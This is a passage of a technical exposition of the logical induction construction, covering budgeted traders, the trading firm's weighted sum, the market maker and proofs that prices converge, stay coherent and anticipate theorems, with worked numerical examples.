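Proofs can increase what a trader may spend even when none of its shares settle. The earlier portfolio held 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, where arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither sentence alone. A trader who buys it with a budget of 6 dollars has 1 dollar left in the worlds where both sentences are false. When "A or B" appears on the list, those worlds are no longer plausible. In the worst remaining world, the shares are worth 10 dollars, so the trader has 11. It can now risk 11 dollars on another claim, even though A and B will never pay out.

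Demski compares this to a bookmaker who lets a gambler bet without putting money down, because the gambler's existing bets guarantee that he will be "good for it". He concedes that a real bookmaker shouldn't rely on this, since logical bets may never pay. The market allows it so that traders can correct prices that contradict each other. Another participant in the discussion objects that such a bookmaker goes bankrupt if the logic turns out to be inconsistent. Extending credit based on proofs does carry this risk, and the construction doesn't protect against it.

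In Demski's example, a trader holds one bet that pays 10 dollars if A is true and another that pays 2 dollars if B is true. Once "A or B" is on the list, he would treat the trader as having 2 dollars to spend. The 2016 formula is less strict because it compares the trader's possible loss with its money in each world separately. The trader may risk losing up to 10 dollars in worlds where only A is true, as long as the same bet loses no more than 2 dollars in worlds where only B is true.

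The credit has no limit for a sentence already on the list. Suppose a trader with 1 dollar wants a million shares of a sentence at 80 cents each. Before the proof, it can lose the whole price, so the budgeter cuts the order to 1.25 shares. After the proof, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so L is negative and the whole order goes through, although it costs 800,000 dollars. *Passing Troll Bridge*, a forum post on a puzzle in decision theory, points out that a small trader can therefore wait for a proof and then outweigh everyone who bets against the sentence. According to the post, the largest number of shares such a trader can name grows double-exponentially from day to day.

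These huge orders help the market by pushing the price of a proved sentence close to $1. If nobody else trades in the sentence, the market maker has to keep the gain on a million shares below about a tenth of a cent on day 10, so it must set the price within a billionth of a dollar of $1. It raises the price because the budgeter has let a very large order through, without using any information about whether the sentence has been proved.

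*Passing Troll Bridge* also tries a stricter budgeter that limits the number of shares a trader may move, even when the trader would not lose money in any plausible world. Prices still approach 1 after a proof, but so slowly that a trader can exploit the market by rapidly increasing its bets on settled sentences. The market is therefore not a logical inductor. The post argues that all the theorems of the 2016 paper still hold, because the traders in their proofs already keep their bets small or can be adjusted to do so. If that is right, the theorems follow from a condition weaker than the logical induction criterion, though the post only sketches the argument.

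### A good trader stopped too soon

The stop rule can remove a trader that was right. In the five-day example, suppose the claim on day 4 is false. The second trader then earns 40 cents on the half share it sold, which brings it to 50 cents. Its original orders would have put it 30 cents ahead over the four days. The budgeter still stops it on day 5, because on day 4 there was a plausible world in which the claim was true and the original orders had lost 1.20 dollars. The stop is permanent, even though that world is no longer plausible on day 5.

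An accurate forecaster can get into this position through bad luck. Suppose each claim has a one-half chance of being true, so the second trader's probability is exactly right. There is still a 1 in 8 chance that the first three claims are all true, and the budgeter will then stop the trader on day 5 whatever happens on day 4.

The budgeter can also stop a trader that never makes a bad bet. Suppose a trader buys the portfolio of A and B every day for 5 dollars, and the proof of "A or B" appears on day 100. With a budget of 100 dollars, the trader reaches minus 100 on day 20 in the worlds where both sentences are false, and the budgeter stops it from day 21. The shares it already holds are worth at least 200 dollars once the proof appears, so it ends up at least 100 dollars ahead. But it can't buy any more, so its winnings stay limited even if the market repeats the mistake forever.

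With a budget of 495 dollars, the trader stops on day 99, one day before the proof, and fails to exploit the market. With 496 dollars, it never stops, because its net worth never falls below minus 495 dollars, and it goes on to exploit the market.

### Why every trader gets every budget

The right budget for this trader depends on the day of the proof and on the prices until then, so we can't set it when the trader enters. A later proof would require a larger budget, and any single budget for all traders would be too small for some good trader. Giving every trader unlimited credit would bring back the trader that loses 9 cents a day forever.

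Garrabrant and colleagues therefore enter one copy of every trader with a budget of 1 dollar, another with 2 dollars, and so on through the whole numbers. Each copy starts from the same orders and has its own budgeter. The construction gives less weight to copies with larger budgets when it adds them together. IssaRice suggests that fractions of a dollar are unnecessary because the budgets only have to increase without limit, and whole numbers are easy to list in order.

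The budgeter eventually stops every copy of a trader whose plausible losses have no limit, however large that copy's budget. If a trader exploits the market, the budgeter can stop only finitely many of its copies, and the rest trade exactly as the original would.

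## Pooling all traders, and where the winnings come from

The market maker can limit one trader's winnings, but the budgeter turns every trader into infinitely many copies, one for each whole-number budget. A third routine, the trading firm, adds all the copies of all the traders into a single order. It must include every efficiently computable trader, because the logical induction criterion covers all of them, and it must finish adding up the copies each day.

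### Listing every fast trader

No program can decide, for every piece of code, whether it will always finish within some polynomial number of steps. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each program a time limit. They list all pairs of a program and a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, such as n² + 50. On day n, the pair's program receives n and runs for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If it has written a valid order by then, the trader places that order. Otherwise the trader places no order.

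The time limit makes every trader on the list efficiently computable. Every efficiently computable trader is also on the list, because its program is paired at least once with a polynomial that its running time never exceeds. The same program is also paired with polynomials that are too small. For example, a program that needs n³ steps on day n, paired with n² + 50, delivers its orders on days 1 to 4. On day 5 it needs 125 steps but is allowed only 75, so it orders nothing from then on. This entry is harmless, since it is just a trader that stops early. It also doesn't matter that most traders appear on the list many times.

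IssaRice points out that the day number is the program's input and also sets its time limit. If every program had a fixed limit of a million steps, the list would leave out any trader whose orders take ever longer to write. IssaRice also asks whether we could tell from a single order whether its trader is efficiently computable. We can't, because a fast program could contain the text of any one order. Efficient computability depends on the trader's whole infinite sequence of orders.

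### Why trader k starts on day k

Trader k, the trader from the kth pair on the list, orders nothing before day k, so on day n the firm deals only with traders 1 to n. Without this delay, infinitely many traders could name infinitely many sentences between them, and the firm would never finish writing its order. Giving later traders less weight, which IssaRice at first wondered might be enough, would not prevent this.

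The late start changes a trader's net worth by a limited amount. Suppose trader 10 was going to buy a share on day 3 and sell it on day 12. Starting on day 10, it makes only the sale, so it owes a share that it never bought. In any world, its net worth differs from the original by what the missing purchase would have gained or lost, which is at most a dollar. A trader misses only finitely many days and trades finitely many shares on each, so a trader that would exploit the market from day 1 still exploits it when it starts on day k.

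### The firm's order

The firm gives the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Its order on day n is

the sum over all k and b of (1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ) × (the budgeted order of that copy on day n).

If a copy with a weight of 1/4 buys one share, it adds 1/4 of a share to the firm's order. The first trader's 1-dollar copy has a weight of 1/4, its 2-dollar copy 1/8, and so on, so its copies' weights add up to 1/2. The second trader's add up to 1/4, the third's to 1/8, and so on, so all the weights together add up to 1.

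These weights never change, however much a trader wins, but a trader loses influence when the budgeter stops some of its copies.

The sum has infinitely many terms even on day 1, because each trader has infinitely many copies. Nearly all of them place the same order, though. Suppose trader 1 orders one share every day. By the end of day 10 it can't have lost more than 10 dollars, so the budgeter leaves every copy with a budget of 11 dollars or more alone. Those copies have a combined weight of

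1/2¹² + 1/2¹³ + 1/2¹⁴ + … = 1/2¹¹.

The firm works out the orders of the ten smaller copies one by one and then adds the trader's original order once, with a weight of 1/2¹¹.

To do this for every trader, the firm needs a number larger than anything the first n traders could have lost by day n, whatever the prices. It can calculate one from the traders' formulas, working from the inside out. A price is at most 1. The limit for a sum is the sum of the limits for its parts, the limit for a product is the product of those limits, and the safe division 1/max(1, x) is at most 1. The result may be far too high. For example, this method gives a limit of 2 for the difference between two prices, although the difference can't exceed 1. An overestimate only means that the firm handles more copies separately than it needs to.

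### A day in the full market

All the parts of the algorithm are now in place. On day n, it does the following:

1. It runs the first n programs on the list within their time limits and collects their formulas.
2. It runs the deductive process to get the day's list of proved sentences, and the budgeter uses the list to rewrite each trader's order for each budget.
3. The firm multiplies the rewritten orders by their weights and adds them up.
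4. The market maker searches for prices at which the firm's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, and announces them.

The next table shows a very small version of this market. Every day, trader 1 buys one share of a new sentence at any price, and trader 2 sells one share of the same sentence at any price. Every sentence is false, and its refutation is added to the list overnight. The later traders place no orders. The market maker's search tries a price of 0 first, then 1. The weights shown are those of the copies still trading.

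| Day | Weight of trader 1 | Weight of trader 2 | Shares the firm orders | Market maker's allowance (dollars) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | not started | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/32 | 0 |

On day 2, trader 2 sells a share for nothing. The sentence is still undecided that day, so in some plausible world the trader owes a dollar, and the budgeter stops the trader's 1-dollar copy from day 3 on. On day 3, a price of 0 would let the firm gain 37.5 cents, which is more than the allowance, so the price goes to 1. Trader 1 pays a dollar for a worthless share and loses its 1-dollar copy, then does the same on day 4 and loses its 2-dollar copy. On day 5, the two traders' orders cancel, so every price passes the test, and the search settles on 0 because it tries 0 first.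 The price stays at 0 on every later day.

The market maker could also have announced a price of $1 on day 5. Trader 1 would then have lost another copy, and on day 6 the firm would have wanted to sell a sixteenth of a share. The market maker could have allowed this only at a price of 25 cents or less.

The trader that was right never gains influence in this example. Its weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8 and stays there. The price becomes correct because the other trader's weight falls further, from 1/2 to 1/8.

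The table also shows that a new trader may have no effect on the price. On day k, the copies of trader k have a combined weight of 1/2ᵏ, which equals the market maker's allowance for that day. If the trader orders one share and nobody else trades in the sentence, the market maker can announce any price. If the trader waits ten days before placing this order, the allowance has shrunk by a factor of 1,024, and the price has to be at least 99.9 cents.

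### Why no fast trader exploits the market

The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues assumes that some efficiently computable trader exploits this market and derives a contradiction. It uses four results from their paper:

1. *Redundant Enumeration of e.c. Traders* ("e.c." means efficiently computable) puts the trader on the list, at some position k. It still exploits the market if it starts on day k, because the late start costs it a limited amount.
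2. The third part of *Properties of Budgeter* provides a budget b that is large enough for the trader, so the copy with this budget also exploits the market.
3. *Trading Firm Dominance* transfers the exploitation to the firm. By the second part of *Properties of Budgeter*, no copy loses more than its budget, and the weighted budgets of all copies add up to 2 dollars. The firm's net worth is therefore at least (1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ) × (the copy's net worth) − 2 dollars. The copy's net worth has no upper limit, so the firm's has none either, and the firm can't lose more than 2 dollars. The firm exploits the market.
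4. *MarketMaker Inexploitability* states that no trader exploits prices that the market maker has set against it. The firm is the trader it sets them against, so step 3 can't be true.

No efficiently computable trader exploits the market, so the market is a logical inductor. The argument doesn't require the firm itself to be efficiently computable, because the market maker can price against any order whose formulas it receives. Garrabrant and colleagues' 2017 paper states the theorem for any deductive process, so the list of proved sentences needn't come from arithmetic.

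Step 3 depends on giving larger budgets smaller weights. If all budgets had the same weight, the firm's potential losses would be unlimited. One trader's losses could then offset another's winnings forever, as they can without budgets.

### Who pays for the winnings

In every plausible world, the firm's net worth is the weighted sum of its copies' net worths. For a single trader k, the weighted budgets add up to

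(1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) / 2ᵏ = 2/2ᵏ dollars.

The copies of trader 1 can therefore lose at most 1 dollar of the firm's money, those of trader 2 at most 50 cents, and all traders together at most 2 dollars. The market maker's daily allowances add up to less than 1 dollar, so one copy's weighted winnings come from at most 2 dollars lost by the other copies and less than 1 dollar lost by the market maker.

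The market maker takes the other side of whatever the firm buys or sells, so it can also gain, up to 2 dollars over all time. In the five-day example, trader 1 loses a dollar per share on day 3 with a weight of 1/2 and again on day 4 with a weight of 1/4, or 75 cents in all. Trader 2, which was right, gains a dollar per share on both days with a weight of 1/8, or 25 cents in all. The market maker gains the other 50 cents, which is two-thirds of trader 1's loss.

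*Market Logic I* describes a variant in which the market maker takes no risk. Alice has 70 cents to spend on shares, and Bob has 30 cents to back short sales. At a price of 70 cents, Alice buys one share and Bob sells one. The 70 cents Bob receives, plus his own 30, cover the dollar he might owe. If the price falls to 50 cents, Alice is down 20 cents, Bob is up 20 cents, and the market maker is unaffected. Money in that market only moves between traders, as it does among Kelly bettors, whereas in the 2016 construction the traders as a group can also lose money.

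### A limit in dollars

The accounts also give a figure for the most that one trader can win. The 2016 paper doesn't state this limit, but it follows from *MarketMaker Inexploitability* and the second part of *Properties of Budgeter*. If G is the net worth of one copy in some plausible world, then

G / 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ < 1 + 2, so G < 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

If the trader's plausible net worth always stays above minus b, its copy places the same orders as the trader, so the limit applies to everything the trader earns from day k on. The limit is 6,144 dollars for trader 10 with a budget of 1 dollar, and about 100 million dollars for trader 20 with a budget of 5 dollars. Counting the copies with larger budgets as well would halve the limit, since they place the same orders and win the same amount.

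The limit depends on the trader's place on the list, and the order of the list is arbitrary. If the market's designer moved trader 10 to first place, that trader's limit with a budget of 1 dollar would drop to 12 dollars, but at least one other trader would move down and get a higher limit.

A limit on dollars is also a limit on how often the market can make the same mistake. Suppose a trader makes one bet at a time, waits for it to settle, and earns at least 10 cents on each. After m settled bets, its net worth is at least m/10 dollars in every plausible world, so

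m < 30 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

Trader 10 with a budget of 1 dollar can make fewer than 61,440 such bets, while trader 20 with a budget of 5 dollars can make about a billion. These counts don't determine when the bets take place, and years may pass between one settlement and the next.

Traders that raise their stakes as they win reach the limit much sooner. Suppose every claim in some series is true, the price is always 90 cents, and each claim settles before the next one goes on sale. A trader that buys one share each time earns 10 cents per claim. A trader in the same place on the list that starts with 1 dollar and stakes half its money each time grows its money by about 5.6 percent per claim, and would pass 6,144 dollars on the 162nd claim. This can't happen, so the market must stop selling these claims at 90 cents before then.

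If a trader bets by Kelly's rule, the limit in dollars also limits how far its log loss can fall below the market's, because its money grows with that gap. With a budget of 1 dollar, trader 10's log loss could never be more than ln 6,144, or about 8.7, below the market's on the claims it bets on. In the small market of Kelly bettors, the corresponding limit was the logarithm of 1 divided by the bettor's starting share.

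### Is a market the only way?

The 2016 construction produces one set of prices that meets the criterion. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, John Wentworth argues for a stronger result, that any prices meeting the criterion can be represented as the prices in a market of traders. He compares this with decision theory, where it is useful to know that maximising expected utility has certain attractive properties, but better to know that any method with these properties can be represented as maximising expected utility.

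Wentworth's argument starts with a single trader T that has a budget. A second trader M always places the opposite order, so every purchase by one is a sale by the other and the market clears at the given prices. If M had unlimited money, this would work for any prices. But if T exploits the prices, M loses without limit and eventually goes broke. If T can't exploit them, its winnings are bounded, and M can trade forever with a budget above that bound. He then replaces T with the sum of all budgeted polynomial-time traders and lets M trade against that sum.

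The argument for one trader is sound, but it depends on T's winnings staying limited when T is put on a budget. This is not obvious, since a trader might fail to exploit a market only because its losses have no limit, and the budgeter limits them. If the budgeter stops the trader at some point, its holdings no longer change, so their value is limited. If the budgeter never stops it, the trader's own orders already keep its losses within the budget, so its winnings must be limited because the prices meet the criterion.

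Wentworth infers that all traders' combined winnings have a ceiling because each trader's winnings do, but infinitely many ceilings can add up to an unlimited amount. Suppose the 1-dollar copy of trader k could win up to 4ᵏ dollars. At the firm's weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, it would contribute up to 2ᵏ/2 dollars, and M might need unlimited money to pay everyone. Smaller weights solve the problem. At a weight of 1/8ᵏ, the copy would contribute at most 1/2ᵏ dollars, and the total for these copies would stay below a dollar or so. Suitable weights exist for any prices that meet the criterion, but choosing them requires knowing a ceiling for every trader, and the essay gives no way to calculate those ceilings from the prices.

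The 2016 market doesn't have this problem, because the firm as a whole gains less than 1 dollar, so a budget of 1 dollar is enough for M.

Another weakness is that M doesn't determine the prices. Suppose T orders 3(0.8 − p) shares and the price to be represented is 60 cents. If M orders −3(0.8 − p), the two orders cancel at 60 cents, but they also cancel at every other price that M can afford. We can fix this by adding (0.6 − p) to M's order, so that the combined order is 0.6 − p and the market clears only at 60 cents. But M then needs the price in advance. In general, it has to run the program that produces the prices, which may take far more time than a polynomial-time trader has. Wentworth acknowledges that there is "a huge degree of freedom" in choosing M. The representation is correct once we choose the weights and M's order in this way, but it explains little about why the prices are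 what they are, because they are already built into M's order.

A reader replied that Wentworth's market differs from the one in the 2016 paper, where a single "supertrader" faces the market maker and no trader seems to be on the other side. The reader then suggested that the two markets are equivalent, because reversing a polynomial-time trader's trades gives another polynomial-time trader, so the market already contains a counterpart for each trader.

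A trader and its exact opposite don't cancel out in the firm's order, because they have different places on the list. In the five-day example, trader 2 is the exact opposite of trader 1, but it has half the weight and the budgeter stops its copies on different days, so the firm's net order is still to buy on the first four days. If every trader and its opposite did cancel out, the firm would order nothing at any price, and the market maker could announce any prices, including ones that a trader could exploit.

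A better way to connect the two markets is to treat the market maker as the missing trader. Suppose a market contains all the budgeted traders with the firm's weights, as well as an outsider who can never lose more than c dollars, and all orders add up to zero every day. By the same accounting as before, one copy can win at most

(2 + c) × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars,

so every such market meets the criterion, however the outsider chooses its orders. In the 2016 construction, the market maker is the outsider and c is 1, which gives the factor of 3 in the earlier limit. Wentworth's argument, with its weights repaired, provides the other direction, that any prices meeting the criterion come from a market with an outsider whose losses are limited.

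Neither direction requires a program to simulate a market. Wentworth himself notes that another algorithm might arrive at the same prices in some other way. But *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a single price list, repeated every day, can't meet the criterion, even if it contains the prices that a logical inductor approaches in the long run.

In the world where it does best, the trader that exploits such a list is down 1 dollar most of the time and occasionally jumps to a large value. The jumps have no upper limit, which is enough to meet the definition of exploitation. The post discusses whether the definition should require more, for example that the trader's value grows towards infinity and stays high. It also questions whether a market should have to withstand exploitation in this world, which has no finite description.

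## Testing what the market has learned

The construction ensures that no fast trader exploits the market, but this doesn't directly establish anything about particular prices, such as whether the price of an unproved theorem is high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove properties of the prices by contradiction. They suppose that the prices lack some property and describe a fast trader that would then exploit them. No fast trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must have the property.

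A complete proof of this kind has six steps, although some traders can skip one or two:

1. Find the mispricing. Suppose that prices miss the property by some fixed margin on infinitely many days.
2. Smooth the order, so that it changes continuously with the price.
3. Cap the holdings, so that the trader never has too many open bets.
4. Wait for settlement before using the same money again.
5. Bound the loss by finding a figure that the trader's plausible net worth never falls below.
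6. Show that the gain has no limit.

The first step requires a fixed margin and infinitely many days because a trader can't make unlimited gains from a finite number of mistakes. The conclusion is therefore always that, for any margin we choose, larger errors stop after some day, though the proof doesn't tell us which day.

These proofs use only the criterion, so they apply to every logical inductor, not just the 2016 algorithm. They assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict them.

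### A price that never settles

The simplest property to test is that the price of each sentence converges, meaning that it approaches a fixed number. If a price doesn't converge, there are two levels, say 30 and 70 cents, such that the price is below the lower one on infinitely many days and above the higher one on infinitely many others. The obvious way to profit is to buy a share whenever the price is below 40 cents and sell all shares held whenever it is above 60.

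This naive trader has two faults. The first is that its order jumps. It buys a whole share at 39.9 cents and nothing at 40.1, which no permitted formula can do. We can replace the jump with a slope:

low = max(0, min(1, 10 × (0.4 − price))).

This is 0 at 40 cents or more and rises steadily to 1 at 30 cents. The counterpart for selling is

high = max(0, min(1, 10 × (price − 0.6))),

which is 0 at 60 cents or less and reaches 1 at 70 cents.

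The second fault is that the trader buys another share every day the price is low, and the low spells may get longer. If they last 10 days, then 100, then 1,000, the trader buys batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 shares, as in an earlier example. Every batch earns a profit, but the possible losses again have no limit, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

The trader in the full proof keeps count of its shares. Its order on each day is

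(1 − held) × low − held × high,

where "held" is the number of shares it already has, starting from 0. It can buy at most the fraction it still needs to make one share, and it can sell at most what it has. Its holding therefore stays between 0 and 1, however long a low spell lasts.

The next table follows this trader through one cycle of prices.

| Day | Price | Shares bought or sold | Shares held | Net worth if the sentence is false | Net worth if it is true |
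|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | buys 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.175 | +0.325 |
| 2 | 0.30 | buys 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.325 | +0.675 |
| 3 | 0.50 | none | 1.0 | −0.325 | +0.675 |
| 4 | 0.64 | sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.069 | +0.531 |
| 5 | 0.70 | sells 0.6 | 0.0 | +0.351 | +0.351 |

On day 1 the price is halfway down the slope, so the trader buys half a share. By day 5 the trader has sold everything and holds 35.1 cents in cash, whether or not the sentence is true.

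To bound the loss in general, suppose first that every trade had taken place at 50 cents. The trader's cash would then be minus 50 cents for each share it holds. In fact it buys only below 40 cents and sells only above 60, so it does at least 10 cents better on every share it trades:

cash ≥ 0.1 × (shares traded so far) − 0.5 × (shares held).

The trader never holds more than one share, and a share is never worth less than zero, so the trader's net worth is at least minus 50 cents in every world. Each full cycle of buying and selling a share raises this lower bound by 20 cents. If the cycles never stop, the gain has no limit and the trader exploits the market.

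We still have to check that the trader is fast enough. The order on day n depends on the number of shares held, which depends on all earlier orders, so the formula for day n has to contain the formulas for all earlier days. Garrabrant and colleagues count 3n + 2 definitions, which a program can write in polynomial time.

The same argument applies to levels other than 30 and 70 cents. If a price kept dropping below 50 cents and rising above 51, a trader with correspondingly narrower slopes would earn at least half a cent per cycle. Such a trader exists for every pair of levels, so a price cannot swing forever between two levels, however close they are.

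This trader can skip the fourth step because it sells its shares for cash instead of waiting for a proof. The argument therefore also shows that prices converge for sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, even though shares in those sentences never pay out.

The trader makes unlimited gains only in the imaginary market with endless swings. In a real logical inductor, the same trader completes a limited number of cycles and then earns nothing more. Once prices reflect a pattern, knowing it no longer earns a trader money, so the popular summary, in which the best trader grows rich and takes over the price, is misleading here too.

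### What the prices settle to

Convergence alone would allow the price of "1+1=2" to settle at 10 cents. A second theorem, limit coherence, says that the limits of the prices obey the laws of probability. By a result of Haim Gaifman from 1964, it is enough to check three conditions:

- the limit is 1 for every sentence that the axioms prove;
- the limit is 0 for every sentence that they refute;
- if the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B.

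Suppose the price of a provable sentence settled at 90 cents. A trader could wait until the sentence is on the list of proofs and the price is close to its limit, then buy one share every day. By then each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader gains about 10 cents a day. The trader doesn't need smoothing or a cap, because none of these purchases can lose money. If the price of a refutable sentence settled above 0, a trader could sell a share every day instead.

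For the third condition, suppose the axioms rule out A and B both being true, but A settles at 30 cents, B at 40 and "A or B" at 60. Once the list also rules out both being true, the trader buys one share of "A or B" for 60 cents each day and sells one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents. In every plausible world, the share it bought is worth exactly as much as the two it sold, so it keeps the 10-cent difference.

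Each of these traders starts trading on a day written into its program. Nobody has to know the right day, and no program could work it out for all sentences. The proof only requires that a trader with the right day exists, because the criterion covers every fast trader, including those whose day is right by accident.

In the limit, the prices make B at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, which is the rule from the start of the first section that no real reasoner can follow. The limiting price of a sentence is also above 0 if the axioms don't refute it and below 1 if they don't prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem non-dogmatism. The trader behind it is the one from the earlier table that keeps buying shares of an undecidable sentence as the price falls towards 0.

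Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 already had this property. Coherence in the limit also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A market could price both "this program outputs 0 on input 7" and "this program outputs 1 on input 7" at a dollar until somebody has run the program, and its prices could still converge to the right values. To show that a market anticipates proofs, we need theorems about prices on the days before the proofs appear.

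### Theorems priced before their proofs

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. We can prove it for any one input by running the program, but this may take a very long time. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". A computer can write this sentence quickly even if it could never finish running the program.

The provability induction theorem covers lists like this one. If a program can write the nth sentence in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, and every sentence on the list is a theorem, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If every sentence is refutable instead, the price approaches 0. We need both results to test the market, because a market that priced every sentence at 1 would satisfy the first.

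The length of the proofs doesn't matter. If the nth proof takes 2ⁿ days to appear, the proof of sentence 30 arrives after about a billion days, but the market still has to price the sentence by day 30. The price of sentence n is guaranteed to be close to a dollar on day n once n is large enough, though 30 may not be large enough.

To prove this, suppose the nth sentence costs less than 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n. The main idea is the same as in the earlier example of a patient trader, who buys one theorem and waits for its proof before buying another. The trader in the published proof differs in two ways. First, its order varies smoothly with the price, so it may buy a fraction of a share, and its open purchases can total at most one share. For example, it might start buying when the price falls to 95 cents, and buy as much as this cap allows at 90 cents or less.

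Second, the trader needs a fast way to check whether a sentence has settled. Running the deductive process to produce today's list might take too long, so on day n the trader goes through the lists for days 1 to n and spends at most n steps on each. If one of these checks finishes and shows that the list settles the sentence, the trader counts the bet as closed. Otherwise it treats the bet as open, although the sentence may already have settled. The checks take a total of about n² steps, and the trader eventually detects every settlement because it allows more steps each day.

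The trader can't lose more than a dollar, since it has at most one share open and every settled share has made a profit of at least 5 cents. It also never permanently stops buying. If it did, its open bets would all settle, the cap would allow another purchase, and it would buy on the next day with a low price. Its gains therefore have no limit, however long the proofs take.

The theorem also covers schedules faster than one sentence a day. If a program can write the nth sentence quickly, it can also write sentence 2n quickly. Applying the theorem separately to the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences shows that the market eventually learns two new sentences a day. The same reasoning works for sentence n² on day n, or for any other polynomial. Another theorem, persistence of knowledge, shows that for large enough n, the price of sentence n stays close to a dollar every day from day n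 on, even before its proof arrives.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program that writes the list in the theorem to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas faster than anyone could prove them. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one without a proof.

The same argument applies to whether programs halt, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. If a program halts, running it proves that it does. So if we can quickly write a list of programs that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches 1 as n grows, however long the programs take to halt. Suppose instead that none of the listed programs halts, but the axioms can't prove it. For each program, the price of "this program halts" then stays above 0 in the limit. But the price on day n of "the nth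 program halts within 2ⁿ steps" approaches 0, because we can refute each such claim by running the program for that many steps. The same holds if we replace 2ⁿ with any other computable function, however fast it grows.

### Claims that exclude each other

We can use provability induction for the claim that the three-output program outputs 0, 1 or 2, but not for claims about which one it outputs. The sentences "the output on input n is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" are each true for some n and false for others, so none of the three sequences consists only of theorems. We can still test whether their prices are consistent with each other.

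Suppose a fast program can write each of k lists of sentences, and for every n the axioms prove that exactly one of the k sentences numbered n is true. Then the sum of the prices of those k sentences on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

If the three sentences cost 50, 30 and 10 cents on some day, a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out every world in which none or more than one of them is true, the three shares together are worth exactly a dollar. If the prices add up to more than a dollar, the trader sells one share of each. Neither trade requires predicting the program's output. As before, the trader smooths its orders and waits for one set of shares to settle before it trades the next.

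Garrabrant and colleagues prove a much more general version, called affine coherence. It covers any inequality between weighted sums of truth values, as long as a fast program can write the inequalities and the weights stay below a fixed limit. Suppose each group in a series contains seven sentences, of which exactly three are true. The seven prices must then add up to nearly 3 on the group's own day, even if nobody can tell which three are true. As evidence comes in, individual prices rise or fall, but the total stays near 3. Similarly, if an error in one program always makes another program output 0, the price of "the other program outputs 0" can't stay noticeably below the price of "the first program has an error".

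### Digits that nobody can predict

The first section suggested 10 percent as the natural probability that a remote digit of pi is a 7. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits, we might expect the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" to be near 10 cents on day n.

Computing the nth digit of pi takes only a polynomial number of steps. On day n, a fast program can work out the digit and write down either "the nth digit is a 7" or its negation, whichever is true. The resulting sentences are all theorems, so by provability induction their prices approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits much further out, at positions given by the Ackermann function. Its first values are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out in decimal digits. A program can quickly write the sentence about the nth of these digits, but no known method finds the digit quickly.

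Selection rules give "nobody can predict" a precise meaning. A selection rule gives each sentence on the list a weight between 0 (not selected) and 1 (fully selected), and the weights must add up to infinity. A fast program has to write the rule, and the rule may depend on prices, but only continuously, as with a trader's orders. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every such rule, the proportion of true sentences among those selected approaches p. By the theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p if the list is pseudorandom in this sense, a fast program can write it, and the axioms settle every sentence on it.

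Suppose p is 10 percent but the price is 6 cents or less on infinitely many days. The trader begins to buy at 8 cents and buys as much as its cap allows at 6 cents or less. As before, it never has more than one share open. The amounts that it buys are themselves a selection rule, since a fast program writes them and they depend continuously on the prices. So the proportion of its shares that pay out must approach 10 percent. From some day on, it is always at least 9 percent. The trader paid at most 8 cents a share, so its plausible net worth is then at least

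0.01 × (shares bought so far) − 1 dollars,

where the 1 dollar allows for bets that are still open. If it has bought 1,000 shares by then, it is at least 9 dollars ahead. If the price were too high on infinitely many days, a trader could sell in the same way.

Unlike the buyer of theorems, this trader can lose on shares that have settled. Its first 200 shares might all turn out worthless, which could cost it 16 dollars. The assumption of pseudorandomness limits these losses, because a bad run has to end before the proportion can approach 10 percent, but we can't calculate the limit in advance. Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 100 percent, and Garrabrant and colleagues derive their full proof of it from this theorem.

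The theorem doesn't show that the digits of pi are unpredictable. Mathematicians haven't proved that a tenth of the digits are 7s. If a fast program could predict the Ackermann digits slightly better than chance, prices would have to reflect its predictions instead. Selection rules may use prices, so whether a list counts as pseudorandom can also depend on the market.

### A good forecaster with a terrible record

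Each theorem so far has started from a fact about the sentences and derived the price. Calibration starts from the price and derives a fact about the sentences. In the everyday sense, a market is calibrated if, when it prices many sentences at 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are true. The proved result is weaker than this.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a cluster claims that the same Ackermann digit of pi is even. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 cents is the right price for every sentence. The table shows the record of a market with this price if the first five clusters turn out true, false, true, false and true.

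| Clusters so far | Sentences | True sentences | Proportion true | Average price minus proportion true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | −0.50 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 9% | +0.41 |
| 3 | 111 | 101 | 91% | −0.41 |
| 4 | 1,111 | 101 | 9% | +0.41 |
| 5 | 11,111 | 10,101 | 91% | −0.41 |

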